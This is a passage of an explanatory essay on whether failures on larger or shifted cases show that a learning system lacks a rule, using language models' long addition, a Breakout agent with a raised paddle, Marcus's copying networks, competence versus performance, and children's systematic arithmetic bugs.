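# Does failure on larger cases show that a system has not learned the rule? Arithmetic and game-playing agents as test cases

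## What does it mean to learn a rule rather than its examples?

Someone who learns a rule acquires a finite instruction that determines the right answer for every case in an unlimited range. The usual example is column addition, the method schools teach for adding numbers on paper, which gives the sum of any two whole numbers, however long, in a handful of steps. Learning examples provides only some of the answers. On small sums, a pupil with a good memory looks much like one who has learned the rule. It is also difficult to tell the two kinds of learning apart in computer programs that learn from examples, as today's AI systems do for most of their abilities.

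Language models have won medals at international mathematics competitions, yet *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models of 2025 became less accurate at plain addition as the numbers grew longer. Many writers infer from such a record that the system never learned addition, because a system that has the rule should apply it equally well at every size. We can call this inference the uniformity argument. People reason similarly about game-playing programs that master a game and then fail when someone shifts one object on the screen.

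### One column at a time

Take 147 + 291. The adder writes one number under the other, so that units stand under units, and works from the right.

```
   1
   147
 + 291
 -----
   438
```

In 147 + 291, the units give 7 + 1 = 8. The tens give 4 + 9 = 13, so the adder writes the 3 and carries a 1 into the hundreds, where 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Nearly the whole method is to add each column and carry a 1 to the next column on the left whenever the sum exceeds 9.

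The carry is never more than 1, because the largest possible column sum is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. Each step therefore depends only on two digits and whether a carry came in, however long the numbers are. Adding two 100-digit numbers means repeating this step 100 times, without having to learn anything new.

Now suppose that someone stores the answers instead. A complete table of sums for the whole numbers from 0 to 9,999 has 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million entries, or about half that if 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 count as one sum. The table has no entry for 10,000 + 1, and extending it to numbers with one more digit makes it a hundred times larger, with 10 billion entries. A person who uses the rule needs only the hundred sums of single digits and the carry.

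The first model of the IBM 1620, a small scientific computer announced in 1959, had no circuits for addition. It looked up each pair of digits in a hundred-digit table held in memory, and it could add numbers of any length that fit in its memory. A system can therefore use a rule for addition and still look things up, as even a practised adult does in recalling that 4 + 9 is 13. The difference between learning the rule and learning its examples is whether the system stores steps it can combine to solve any addition problem or stores whole problems.

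### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic on adjustable numbers, often billions of them. In training, a computer feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps with one example after another, thousands or millions of times.

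Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of the Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, trained networks to add in this way. A typical example paired the question "What is 52 plus 148?" with the answer "200", with no mention of columns or carrying. The network ends up with whatever method training happened to produce, which nobody wrote in or can read off the examples.

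A neural network can get addition wrong even though the processor running it adds without error. The processor is adding the network's internal numbers, and the digits in the question reach the network only as pieces of text, like the words around them.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that reads and writes text in chunks called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. The transformer computes a list of numbers for each token, and every layer revises that list using the lists for other tokens. After the last layer, the transformer scores every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, producing the answer one token at a time.

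Both features make arithmetic awkward. Token boundaries may not line up with place-value columns. For example, Nogueira and colleagues note that "132" might split into "1" and "32", while "232" splits into "23" and "2". According to Bie and colleagues, GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, with a shorter token for any remainder, whereas Google's Gemma 3 uses one token per digit. GPT-5 therefore splits 12345678 into 123, 456, 78, and 1234567 into 123, 456, 7. Both numbers start with the token 123, but it is worth ten times as much in the longer one.

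The other difficulty is the order of writing. Column addition runs from right to left, but a language model writes from left to right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, Van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) attributes these models' trouble with addition to this mismatch. In 52 + 148, the units add up to 10, and carrying the 1 brings the tens to 10 as well. Carrying again brings the hundreds to 2. A model that answers directly must account for both carries before it writes its first digit.

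Game-playing programs learn differently, because nobody supplies the right answers. In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, a program that acts) observes a situation, chooses an action and sometimes receives a reward, such as points. Training makes the agent more likely to choose actions that tended to bring more reward. The result is a policy, a mapping from observations to actions. Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), a post by an AI company that worked on robotics, describes the usual kind of agent as mapping patterns of pixels on the screen to actions such as "move left" or "move right", and as learning this mapping through long trial and error.

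Researchers often use Breakout, an Atari arcade game from 1976, to test game-playing agents. Rows of bricks fill the top of the screen, and the player slides a paddle along the bottom to bounce a ball up at them. When the ball hits a brick, the brick disappears and the player scores. If the ball gets past the paddle, the player loses a turn or, in Vicarious' version, points.

### What the learner may have acquired

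People who say that a pupil or a program "has learned addition" may mean that the learner gives right answers over some range of sums, has a procedure that produces those answers, or can explain the procedure. Pupils usually acquire all three together at school, so it is easy to take one as proof of another.

Even in people, applying a rule correctly and being able to explain it don't always go together. A child may carry correctly for years without being able to say why the 1 moves to the left, and a teacher who explains it well may still miscopy a digit. A right answer also isn't enough to tell which procedure someone used. For example, someone can work out 147 + 291 by adding 300 and subtracting 9, and get the same 438 as someone who added column by column.

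*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) examines language models' answers separately from their written working. The researchers trained models from scratch on two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter thirteen places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in succession, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the final one.

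Replacing and then moving gives the same final string as moving and then replacing, in this case CCYRN. When researchers asked models trained on only one order to use the other, the models always gave the right final string but never the right intermediate string. When models trained only on the other combinations had to apply the same operation twice, they always gave the right intermediate string but gave the right final string in only 0.01 per cent of cases.

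Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were reproducing patterns from training and not reasoning. That is a large conclusion to draw from a toy task, but the results do seem to show that a model can reach a wrong answer through correct working, or a correct answer through faulty working. The working that a model writes can also differ from the computation inside it. Earlier experiments, which they cite, found that final answers often stayed the same when researchers corrupted or deleted the written steps, so a model's account of how it adds is weak evidence of the computation it performs.

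### Three kinds of new case

When an observer can judge a system only by its answers, the choice of test problems matters. The easiest test uses new problems of the same size as those in training. For example, a network might train on sums of up to fifteen digits and then be tested on other sums of up to fifteen digits. Nogueira and colleagues call this interpolation. One of their models scored close to 100 per cent at this size after training on only 1,000 sums, provided that the text marked the place value of each digit. There are about 10³⁰ pairs of numbers with up to fifteen digits, so a table of remembered sums would have answered almost none of the test questions. The model must therefore have had some method, but this kind of success does not show whether the method depends on the lengths that occurred in training.

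Larger cases test this. Success on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalisation. In the same study, three models trained on numbers of up to fifteen digits got no additions right at twenty digits. The largest model, trained on up to fifty digits, got 98.8 per cent of additions right on a test made up mostly of sixty-digit numbers. Tests on larger cases can therefore give very different results.

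In the remaining kind of case, the size stays the same but something else changes, such as the wording of a question, the spacing of its digits or the arrangement of a game. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language processing, describes covariate shift, in which the inputs differ from those in training but the right answer to any given input does not. If x is the input and y is the answer, p(x) changes while p(y|x) remains the same. Under covariate shift, a test can show whether a model has learned the underlying task. If the right answers change too, failure is weak evidence that it hasn't. For example, if someone reversed the controls of Breakout, so that "left" moved the paddle right, an agent that had learned the old game perfectly would start by losing.

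For a neural network, a change in size is hard to separate from other changes to the input. A person adding by hand can treat a ten-digit number as a nine-digit number with one more column. GPT-5's tokenizer splits the nine-digit number into three tokens of three digits each and gives the tenth digit its own token. A longer sum may also put digits at positions in the text where the network has not been trained to handle them. The rule of addition is the same in every case, but a test meant to vary only the size of the numbers has also varied the form of the input.

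### Long sums and a raised paddle

Long addition is the cleaner of the two cases because the rule is the same for numbers of any length, and each sum has one right answer that anyone can check. Bie and colleagues at Google asked a range of models "What is A + B? Write just the answer", using a hundred random pairs of numbers at each length from one digit to a hundred. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could write and run short programs.

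The other case comes from *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017), the research behind the Vicarious post. The researchers trained a standard reinforcement-learning agent on ordinary Breakout, moved the paddle up by a few pixels, and let the agent play without further training, a test of zero-shot transfer. The agent had played the original game well, but it now averaged less than one point per game when it worked from the image alone. Balls bounced and bricks vanished exactly as before, but the best move at a given moment was slightly different because the ball reaches a raised paddle sooner. One policy could cover both layouts, because the screen shows where the paddle is, but an agent trained with only one paddle height has had no occasion to learn it.

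A hundred-digit sum has more columns than a three-digit sum, so there is more to keep track of and there are more places to go wrong. A system that had learned the rule might conceivably fail for that reason alone. Raising the paddle changes the layout of the game without making the task longer, so if the agent fails there, the amount of work cannot explain the failure.

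## Why should someone who understands addition be able to add numbers of any length?

Anyone who can add three-digit numbers on paper can usually add ten-digit numbers without another lesson. The uniformity argument runs the same thought backwards. In full, it goes like this:

1. The rule of addition covers whole numbers of every length and requires the same step in every column.
2. To learn addition is to learn this rule, and not a version of it that stops at some length.
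3. A system that has learned the rule applies it equally well to short and long numbers.
4. This system adds short numbers well and long numbers badly.
5. Therefore, this system has not learned addition.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The addition rule works for numbers of any length, and testing can establish the system's record, so the disputes are about premises 2 and 3. Premise 3 assumes that the system can read a long number correctly and that nothing interferes with its calculation. The conclusion also leaves no room for a system that has partly learned addition.

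### Copying even numbers

Gary Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, used this kind of reasoning against fellow psychologists who hoped to explain language and thought through neural networks alone, with no rules in the mind. People routinely apply relationships they know to things they have never encountered. For example, an English speaker who hears that *blicket* is a verb can immediately form *blicketing*. Marcus argued that the mind does this by performing operations over variables, which are placeholders like the x in algebra. An operation such as "copy x" works the same way whatever x is.

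In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) gives a small example in which a learner sees four pairs and has to complete a fifth.

```
 input    output
 1010     1010
 0100     0100
 1110     1110
 0000     0000
 1111     ?
```

The people Marcus asked answered 1111. Read as binary numbers, the four examples are the even numbers 10, 4, 14 and 0, while 1111 is 15. Every even binary number ends in 0, so the examples fit the instructions "copy all four digits" and "copy the first three digits and then write 0" equally well. When Marcus trained a small network on even numbers only, it generally produced 1110.

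The reason lies in how the network learned. It had one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with a few units in between. Training adjusted the connections by back-propagation, still the standard method, which changes each connection's strength, or weight, by the following amount:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

The last digit was 0 in every example, so its input unit always had an activation of 0. The change to a connection's weight is proportional to that activation, so the connections leading out of the unit kept their random starting values. The error signal for the last output unit depends only on that unit's own target and activation. Its target was always 0, so it learned to produce 0. Training the network to copy the other three digits therefore did not help it copy the fourth.

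In Marcus's original experiment, the network learned to copy strings of ten binary digits when it trained on all 1,024 of them. When he trained it only on the even numbers, it failed on the odd ones. Changing the number of units, the number of layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference.

Marcus concludes that networks of this type do not acquire an operation over variables, though he thinks other networks can have one. If a single input unit represents a whole number by its level of activation, and a connection with a weight of 1 joins it to a single output unit, the network copies any number. Marcus regards that network as a physical version of "copy x". He also grants that 1110 is a reasonable answer, because a final 1 never occurred in the training examples, but he objects that people draw a different inference.

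Every string in these experiments has the same length, so the experiments do not test longer numbers directly. But in a network with separate nodes for each position, a longer input needs nodes that training never adjusted. Marcus makes this point about a network that predicts which way a balance beam will tip. Training on beams 100 units wide would not prepare it for beams 104 units wide, because what it learns about one position does not carry over to another. Marcus could derive this failure from the equations that governed learning. His derivation doesn't extend to transformers as it stands, because they apply the same weights to every token. People who make the same inference about a language model often have only its wrong sums as evidence.

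### How much a failure proves

Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, defends the strong version of the uniformity argument. For a rule that admits no exceptions, Wei writes, "any accuracy below 100% proves that the model has not learned the rule". On this view, a model that gets 95 per cent of sums right has not learned 95 per cent of addition. It has learned some statistical pattern that happens to agree with addition over the range of its training. Wei compares it with a child who understands addition and therefore never makes 2 + 2 equal 5, and calls the human brain the only known system that generalises perfectly over length. (Wei's own small network, in the same paper, reportedly added binary numbers of up to a million digits without error.)

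The comparison with the child is less helpful than it looks, because 2 + 2 has only one column. Wei's evidence about human learning comes from research in which children came to grasp that every number has a next one, which is weak evidence of how accurately they add long numbers. Adults sometimes drop carries in long sums. If any accuracy below 100 per cent proved that the rule was missing, an accountant who dropped one carry in forty years would never have learned to add. One clear case of a system that has the rule and still makes an error is enough to refute this strong version of the claim. A correct addition program on a computer with a faulty memory chip would seem to qualify. A defender could reply that the program has the rule and the faulty computer does not, but by the same reasoning the accountant would not have the rule either.

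Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, set a more moderate standard. They allow accuracy to fall as numbers get longer, since each extra column is another chance for error, but hold that if a system uses a single procedure, its accuracy should never rise again at greater lengths. They tested twelve language models on numbers of up to twenty digits. Many of the models became less accurate at four to six digits, recovered at eight to ten, and then declined again. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were using methods, or remembered fragments, that suited particular lengths.

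That seems a fair inference about a system that reads all numbers in the same way. A language model may not, because its tokenizer can divide a seven-digit number differently from a six-digit one. A single procedure could then receive cleaner input at some larger sizes and do better there. Finding a system that uses one procedure at every length but is sometimes more accurate on longer numbers would refute the moderate version.

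A smooth decline in accuracy as numbers get longer is not strong evidence of understanding either. When Yan and colleagues replaced the ten digits with arbitrary symbols, accuracy fell more steadily with length, as their standard requires, but it was far lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99.81 per cent with ordinary digits, while no model scored more than about 7.5 per cent with the symbols. People might also stumble at first, because they know single-digit sums by heart in the usual notation, but they would probably recover.

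The same researchers checked whether models that solved A + B also solved B + A. Some failed on up to 20 per cent of pairs. Because an isolated mismatch could be a slip, the researchers asked each question ten times and counted a pair as a failure only if the mismatch occurred at least five times. These repeated failures are harder to excuse than an error on a long sum, because A + B and B + A involve the same columns and carries.

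The evidential version is the most cautious of the three. It holds only that failure makes it less likely that the system learned the rule. How much less likely depends on how often a system with the rule would fail the same test:

odds of the rule after a failure = odds before × (chance of failing with the rule ÷ chance of failing without it)

Suppose an observer thinks a system is as likely as not to have learned the rule for addition. On a short test, a system with the rule might fail 10 per cent of the time and a system without it 90 per cent. A failure would then lower the probability that the system has the rule from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. On a much longer test, a system with the rule might fail 80 per cent of the time and a system without it every time, so a failure would lower the probability only to about 44 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a failure at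 a hundred digits may be weaker evidence that a system lacks the rule than a failure at five.

To refute the evidential version for a particular test, someone would have to show that systems with the rule fail the test as often as systems without it. A single counterexample would not be enough. But applying the argument requires some estimate of how reliably a system with the rule would carry it out.

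### Whether the system could read the longer case

Jeff Elman, whose language networks Marcus had criticised, replied the same year in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He argues that nobody should expect a network to respond properly to a feature that never varied in its training data, because animals don't do so either. He cites a 1970 experiment in which a cat raised in surroundings without horizontal stripes failed to develop neurons that respond to horizontal edges. Similarly, Japanese speakers have difficulty telling the English sounds *r* and *l* apart. Human subjects may seem to generalise more freely than networks because the "new" items in an experiment consist of features they have met many times outside it.

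Elman also described a network that did learn to handle a use of a word that was missing from its training. The network learned to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language, and its training sentences used "boy" as a subject but never as an object. After 1,000 and 5,000 rounds of training, it gave "boy" little weight as the next word after "the girl talks to", but after 10,000 rounds it treated "boy" as a possible object. By then "boy" had appeared in so many of the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob" that the network represented it in much the same way.

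Marcus was not persuaded. He points out that predicting that some familiar type of word can come next is easier than copying, because copying requires a different output for every input. He also trained a network to invert all sixteen four-digit binary strings, turning each 1 into 0 and each 0 into 1, and then to copy only the even ones, with a separate input unit indicating which task to perform. Unlike the cat, which lacked experience with horizontal stripes, the network had plenty of experience with a 1 in the last column, but it still could not copy 1111. Unfamiliarity with the digit therefore can't be the whole explanation. The network seems to have needed practice copying a 1 in that position, and people apparently do not.

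Elman's objection still partly applies to length. A network trained only on short numbers may handle carries correctly but lose track of digit positions in longer numbers. The objection is weaker for a large language model, which has trained on long texts and presumably many long numbers. Marcus's inversion experiment suggests testing this by training the network on long numbers in some other task, then checking whether its skill at adding short numbers extends to long ones.

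### Rules with a limited range

Premise 2 rules out learning addition only up to some length. People do learn some things in this restricted way. Marcus describes a 1996 experiment by Ghahramani, Wolpert and Jordan in which volunteers pointed at targets on a screen with a computer mouse. The researchers secretly altered the feedback at one or two locations, and the volunteers adjusted their aim to compensate, most at those locations and less the further away they pointed. Marcus therefore thinks we need experiments in each domain to find out whether learners generalise freely or only near the examples they have met.

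A network could add by a method that is neither a table of answers nor the full rule. For example, it could have fifteen column adders in a row, each of which has separately learned the single-digit sums and passes any carry to the next. Together they would solve every sum with numbers of up to fifteen digits, but they could not add a sixteenth column. Marcus similarly describes his own networks as sets of independent classifiers, one for each output unit.

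Someone who accepts premise 2 has to say that the row of adders has not learned addition, and that is a defensible use of the word "learned". But it would be wrong to infer that the network memorised its sums or could not carry, because it lacks only the instruction to continue for as many columns as there are. An abrupt collapse just beyond the training length fits a missing instruction as well as it fits memorisation, so we need further evidence to tell which explanation is right.

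A system may have the unlimited rule even if it fails above a certain size. Marcus himself notes that a program that can store numbers only up to 2⁶⁴ cannot copy 2⁶⁴ + 1, and that people have finite resources too.

### Knowing addition by degrees

Online discussions of language models have often turned on whether a system can partly know how to add. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, studied networks that first memorise their training examples and much later arrive at a general method. A reader commented that there might be a spectrum of understanding between the two, and imagined four models:

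- One has memorised every sum of up to four digits.
- One has a method that works up to five digits, but makes mistakes from six digits on.
- One can add numbers of any length that fits into its input.
- One can add only single digits, but it can follow written instructions, and picks up long addition from an explanation in the question.

The reader also wrote a test to tell the four models apart. In it, the reader explained long addition, worked through 998 + 723, and then asked for 4003739475 + 9630331118. The model with the unlimited method and the model that follows instructions should both pass, and the other two should fail. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered 13634120593, but the correct sum is 13634070593. When the digits in the question were separated by spaces, its answer was one digit too short.

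Nine of the eleven digits in the first answer were right, so it doesn't look like a guess. But one attempt isn't enough to determine whether the model's method stops working at six digits or the model knows the method and made a mistake. The model that follows instructions is a harder case for the uniformity argument, because it would fail any test of sums beyond single digits without instructions, but could add long numbers after reading a few paragraphs of them. Real models may not have been much like it, since Yan and colleagues found that stating the rules of addition in the prompt lowered accuracy by 29.49 per cent.

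Other commenters thought of knowledge in terms of probability. Programs usually choose each token partly at random, so a model may give a wrong answer on one attempt and the right one on the next. The right answer is unlikely to be luck, because there are 90 billion eleven-digit numbers, and a model that produces the correct one even a tenth of the time has ruled out nearly all the others. Some concluded that a wrong answer cannot disprove knowledge, although a correct one can prove it. But one participant wondered whether "knowing" still meant anything definite if most of the model's other answers were nonsense.

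On the opposite side, one commenter said that a person who can add three-digit numbers will probably do well with five-digit ones, and suspected that the models' mistakes did not resemble those of a human learner at any age. Another described two ways in which larger models might improve. They might just get better at filling the gaps between examples, so that the range of sums they can handle grows gradually. Or, at some size, a real algorithm might become the best way to predict text that contains sums, and that range would suddenly jump. A model that had learned such an algorithm could add fifteen-digit numbers even if its training data included no sums of ten digits or more.

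Marcus returned to the question in 2022 in an exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander. He accepted that GPT-3 gave more right answers than GPT-2, but saw no reason to think that it had gained the comprehension GPT-2 lacked. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander put Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with GPT-3's 63 per cent. Alexander suspected that there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the child had a model of the world, because abstract reasoning develops gradually out of pattern-matching in children and perhaps in networks too, although he put his confidence in this account at close to 50-50. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus replied that it probably does.

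The child's score shows that accuracy comes in degrees, which Marcus had already granted, but it doesn't settle whether the underlying ability does too. Alexander also compares GPT's progress from multiplying two-digit numbers to multiplying three-digit numbers with his own trouble multiplying three-digit numbers in his head. He could presumably do it with pencil and paper, in which case he knows the whole rule but lacks the memory to apply it in his head.

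## Can someone know a procedure and still fail on long cases?

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what people can do because of what they have learned, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion with limited memory and attention. If the distinction is sound, premise 3 of the uniformity argument is false of people, because someone can know the rule and still apply it less well to long numbers than to short ones. Whether the premise is also false of a particular machine depends on what limits that machine.

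### Knowing a language and using it

Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance into linguistics in 1965. Native speakers of English sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday", although they know the past tense of *swim*. They also get lost in long sentences. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked". It has the same grammar as "the dog who bit the cat barked", which is easy to follow. The longer sentence is hard because the listener has to keep the dog in mind until the verb arrives. On Chomsky's view, a speaker's knowledge of grammar covers sentences of any length, but memory limits which ones the speaker can follow. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself, so more memory wouldn't help.

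Firestone, a psychologist, thinks that people who compare humans with machines should use the distinction the way researchers who study infants and animals do. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity. This might be because they don't know that unsupported objects fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Researchers ran a test that needed no hand control, in which infants watched a puppet show where an object floated in the air. The infants stared at the floating object for longer than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall.

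Allowing for a limitation can also support the conclusion that the competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to English sounds. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who grew up in a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never learned to combine them grammatically. Because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, his failure made it more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the capacity for language.

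Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to language models in *Deflating Deflationism*. They examine the robustness strategy, which applies the reasoning of the evidential uniformity argument to all capacities, not just rules. They describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect cheating or memorised answers. They argue that we can infer from a failure that a capacity is missing only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the capacity. It is hard to think of such an explanation in the student's case.

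For language models there are several candidates. Grzankowski and colleagues take three from a 2024 paper by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf:

- **Auxiliary task demands.** The test calls for something besides the capacity in question. In a long sum, a model may have to recover the digits from tokens of unequal length before it can add them.
- **Computational limitations.** The model can't do enough calculation in the form the test allows. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a model that has to answer at once can't add layers for a sum with a long chain of carries.
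- **Mechanistic interference.** Another process in the network disturbs the one that would have given the right answer. A remembered answer to a similar sum might compete with the calculation, for example.

Models' trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry" is a case of the first kind. A model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the failure to a problem of perception, and think it shows little about whether the model can count.

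Firestone also recommends the reverse, putting people under a machine's restrictions. The Google researchers who tested addition up to a hundred digits told the models to write only the answer. A person under the same instruction would have to write the leftmost digit of a hundred-digit sum first, with no scrap paper, and would almost certainly fail. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other creatures and machines against an inflated picture of human competence. People who use the uniformity argument can easily make this mistake by comparing a model's actual answers with those of an imaginary person who has unlimited patience and paper.

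### Mental sums and written sums

Mental arithmetic gets slower and less accurate as the numbers grow. Even with single digits, adults take slightly longer to add 8 + 7 than 3 + 2. With larger numbers, much of the difficulty is in remembering the digits. If someone reads out two *n*-digit numbers, the listener must hold 2*n* digits before adding the first column. After *k* columns, the listener must still hold the 2(*n* − *k*) digits not yet added, *k* digits of the answer and perhaps a carry. For two eight-digit numbers, the listener starts with 16 digits, but most people can repeat back only about seven.

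Someone adding two numbers on paper can see both numbers and the part of the answer already worked out. They have to remember at most one carry, and they can write that down too. Paper therefore keeps the memory load from growing with the length of the numbers. Longer numbers still take more steps, though, and the person can make a mistake in any of them.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that an adder makes a mistake in each column with probability *p*, and that a mistake in one column makes a mistake in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting one column right is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting two right is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and each further column multiplies the result by 1 − *p* again:

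chance of a perfect answer over *n* steps = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An adder who makes one mistake in a thousand columns has *p* = 0.001. The chance of a perfect answer is 99.0 per cent over 10 columns, 90.5 per cent over 100 and 36.8 per cent over 1,000. It falls to one half at about 693 columns. The chance falls even though the adder's knowledge is the same at the thousandth column as at the tenth.

If the adder rechecks each column and catches nine mistakes in ten, *p* falls to 0.0001, and the chance of a perfect answer over 1,000 steps rises from 36.8 to 90.5 per cent. Two systems with the same procedure can therefore perform very differently on long sums if only one checks its work.

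The formula assumes that the error rate per column is the same however long the sum is. For someone adding in their head, the rate presumably rises with length, because longer numbers mean more digits to hold in memory at every column. Accuracy would then fall faster with length than the formula implies.

### What one failed sum shows

Now suppose that a system gets a single forty-digit sum wrong. Before the test, an observer thought it equally likely that the system follows the rule, apart from occasional slips, and that it uses a shortcut which fails on 90 per cent of sums this long. If the rule-follower slips in one column in a thousand, it fails a forty-digit sum with probability 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 3.9 per cent. The even prior odds cancel, which leaves:

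probability of the rule after the failure = 0.039 ÷ (0.039 + 0.90) ≈ 0.04

If the rule-follower slips in one column in fifty, it fails a 40-column sum with probability 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. The same calculation then puts the probability that the system follows the rule at 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.90), or about 0.38. The same failed sum that nearly rules out the rule at the lower slip rate leaves it a serious possibility at this one.

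| Slip rate per column | Rule-follower fails a 40-digit sum | Probability of the rule after one failure | Probability of the rule after one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.9% | 4% | 91% |
| 0.02 | 55% | 38% | 82% |
| 0.056 | 90% | 50% | 50% |

At a slip rate of about 0.056, the rule-follower fails as often as the shortcut-user, so the test can't distinguish them. At 0.02, a correct answer would be stronger evidence than a wrong one. It would raise the observer's confidence that the system follows the rule from 50 per cent to 82 per cent, while a wrong answer would lower it only to 38 per cent.

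Any slip rate used to explain failures on long sums must also fit the system's accuracy on short ones. A system that slips in one column in fifty should get about one five-digit sum in ten wrong. If the rate is constant, accuracy on forty-digit sums should equal accuracy on five-digit sums, raised to the eighth power, because a forty-digit sum has eight times as many columns. A system that gets 99 per cent of five-digit sums right should therefore get about 92 per cent of forty-digit sums right. If it gets 10 per cent right, a constant slip rate can't explain the failures. A defender could reply that the rate rises with length, as it does in mental arithmetic, but would then have to say what overloads the system, and ideally show that removing the load restores accuracy.

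### Slips and wrong procedures

Even if accuracy falls on longer cases in the way slips would predict, that doesn't establish that slips caused the decline. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil who added 328 and 917 and got 1345, which is 100 too many.

```
   11
   328
 + 917
 -----
  1345
```

The units give 8 + 7 = 15, so the pupil wrote 5 and carried 1. The tens give 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, with nothing to carry. But the pupil added the old carry again in the hundreds, getting 3 + 9 + 1 = 13 instead of 12. The researchers suggest that a child who keeps track of carries on their fingers might forget to fold the fingers back.

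This pupil gets every sum of two two-digit numbers right, because a carry from the units has only one column left to go into. With longer numbers, the answer is right only if no column other than the two leftmost produces a carry. Two random digits add up to 9 or less 55 per cent of the time, so the chance of getting a random sum of *n*-digit numbers right is 0.55ⁿ⁻². This is 100 per cent at two digits, 55 per cent at three, 17 per cent at five and less than 1 per cent at ten. A careless adder with a 45 per cent chance of slipping in each column beyond the second would get the same scores, so someone who saw only the scores could not tell the two apart.

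The answers themselves can show whether a pupil is following a faulty method or adding carelessly. The pupil's method gives 1361 for 446 + 815, and 700 for 201 + 399, where two carries have accumulated by the hundreds column. A teacher who has worked out the method can predict these wrong answers. A careless adder would get some such sums right and would make different mistakes on another day.

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton borrowed the programmers' word "bug" for a small fault in a procedure that produces the same kind of wrong answer every time. In a 1978 study, they listed nine common subtraction bugs and compared them with 1,325 students' answers to a 15-problem test. Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, reports that on more than 20 per cent of the answer sheets, every answer was exactly what one of the nine bugs would produce. Another 20 per cent of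 the sheets came close to such a match.

One of the subtraction bugs concerns borrowing. In 305 − 117, the units digit 5 is too small to take 7 from, so the pupil has to borrow from the tens. The tens digit is 0, so the pupil goes on to the hundreds, reduces the 3 to 2, changes the 0 to 9 and turns the 5 into 15. The answer is 188. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, describes pupils who leave out the step that changes 0 to 9. They proceed as follows:

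1. In the units, they reduce the 3 to 2, leave the 0 alone, and work out 15 − 7 = 8.
2. In the tens, they can't take 1 from 0, so they borrow again. The 2 becomes 1, and 10 − 1 = 9.
3. In the hundreds, 1 − 1 = 0.

The pupils answer 98, but they get 315 − 117 right because the tens digit is 1 and they can borrow from it as usual. In Brown and Burton's data, 107 students had a fault in borrowing from zero and missed all six problems that required borrowing from zero. At first they were recorded only as having scored 60 per cent.

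VanLehn reserves the word "slip" for unsystematic mistakes, such as writing 5 for 7 − 3. Experts make them too, so he treats them as noise in performance. Systematic errors come from mistaken or missing knowledge, but they can look random for a long time. Brown and colleagues report that one boy's teacher spent much of a school year thinking his arithmetic was random. In a word problem that required adding 2,975 and 1,828 miles, he answered 3,191. Whenever a column sum reached 10 or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and forgot the other digit. So 5 + 8 = 13 gave 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 = 17 gave 1, and 2 + 1 gave 3. The teacher, who saw only the final answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

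Such cases are evidence that not every scattered error is a slip, and that these pupils had learned more than examples. Brown and colleagues found that pupils were good at following procedures but often had the wrong ones. The boy with 3,191 applied the same procedure to numbers he had never seen. A pupil who fails to change 0 to 9 knows every other step of subtraction and needs one correction, while someone who had merely memorised answers would have to start again.

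### Whether competence can excuse any failure

A critic may object that separating competence from performance makes it impossible to refute the claim that a system knows a rule. If the system gets long sums wrong, its defenders can say that it ran out of memory, misread the digits or lost concentration, and they can say the same if it gets short sums wrong. By this reasoning, even a calculator that answers 7 to every question might be fully competent at arithmetic but perform badly.

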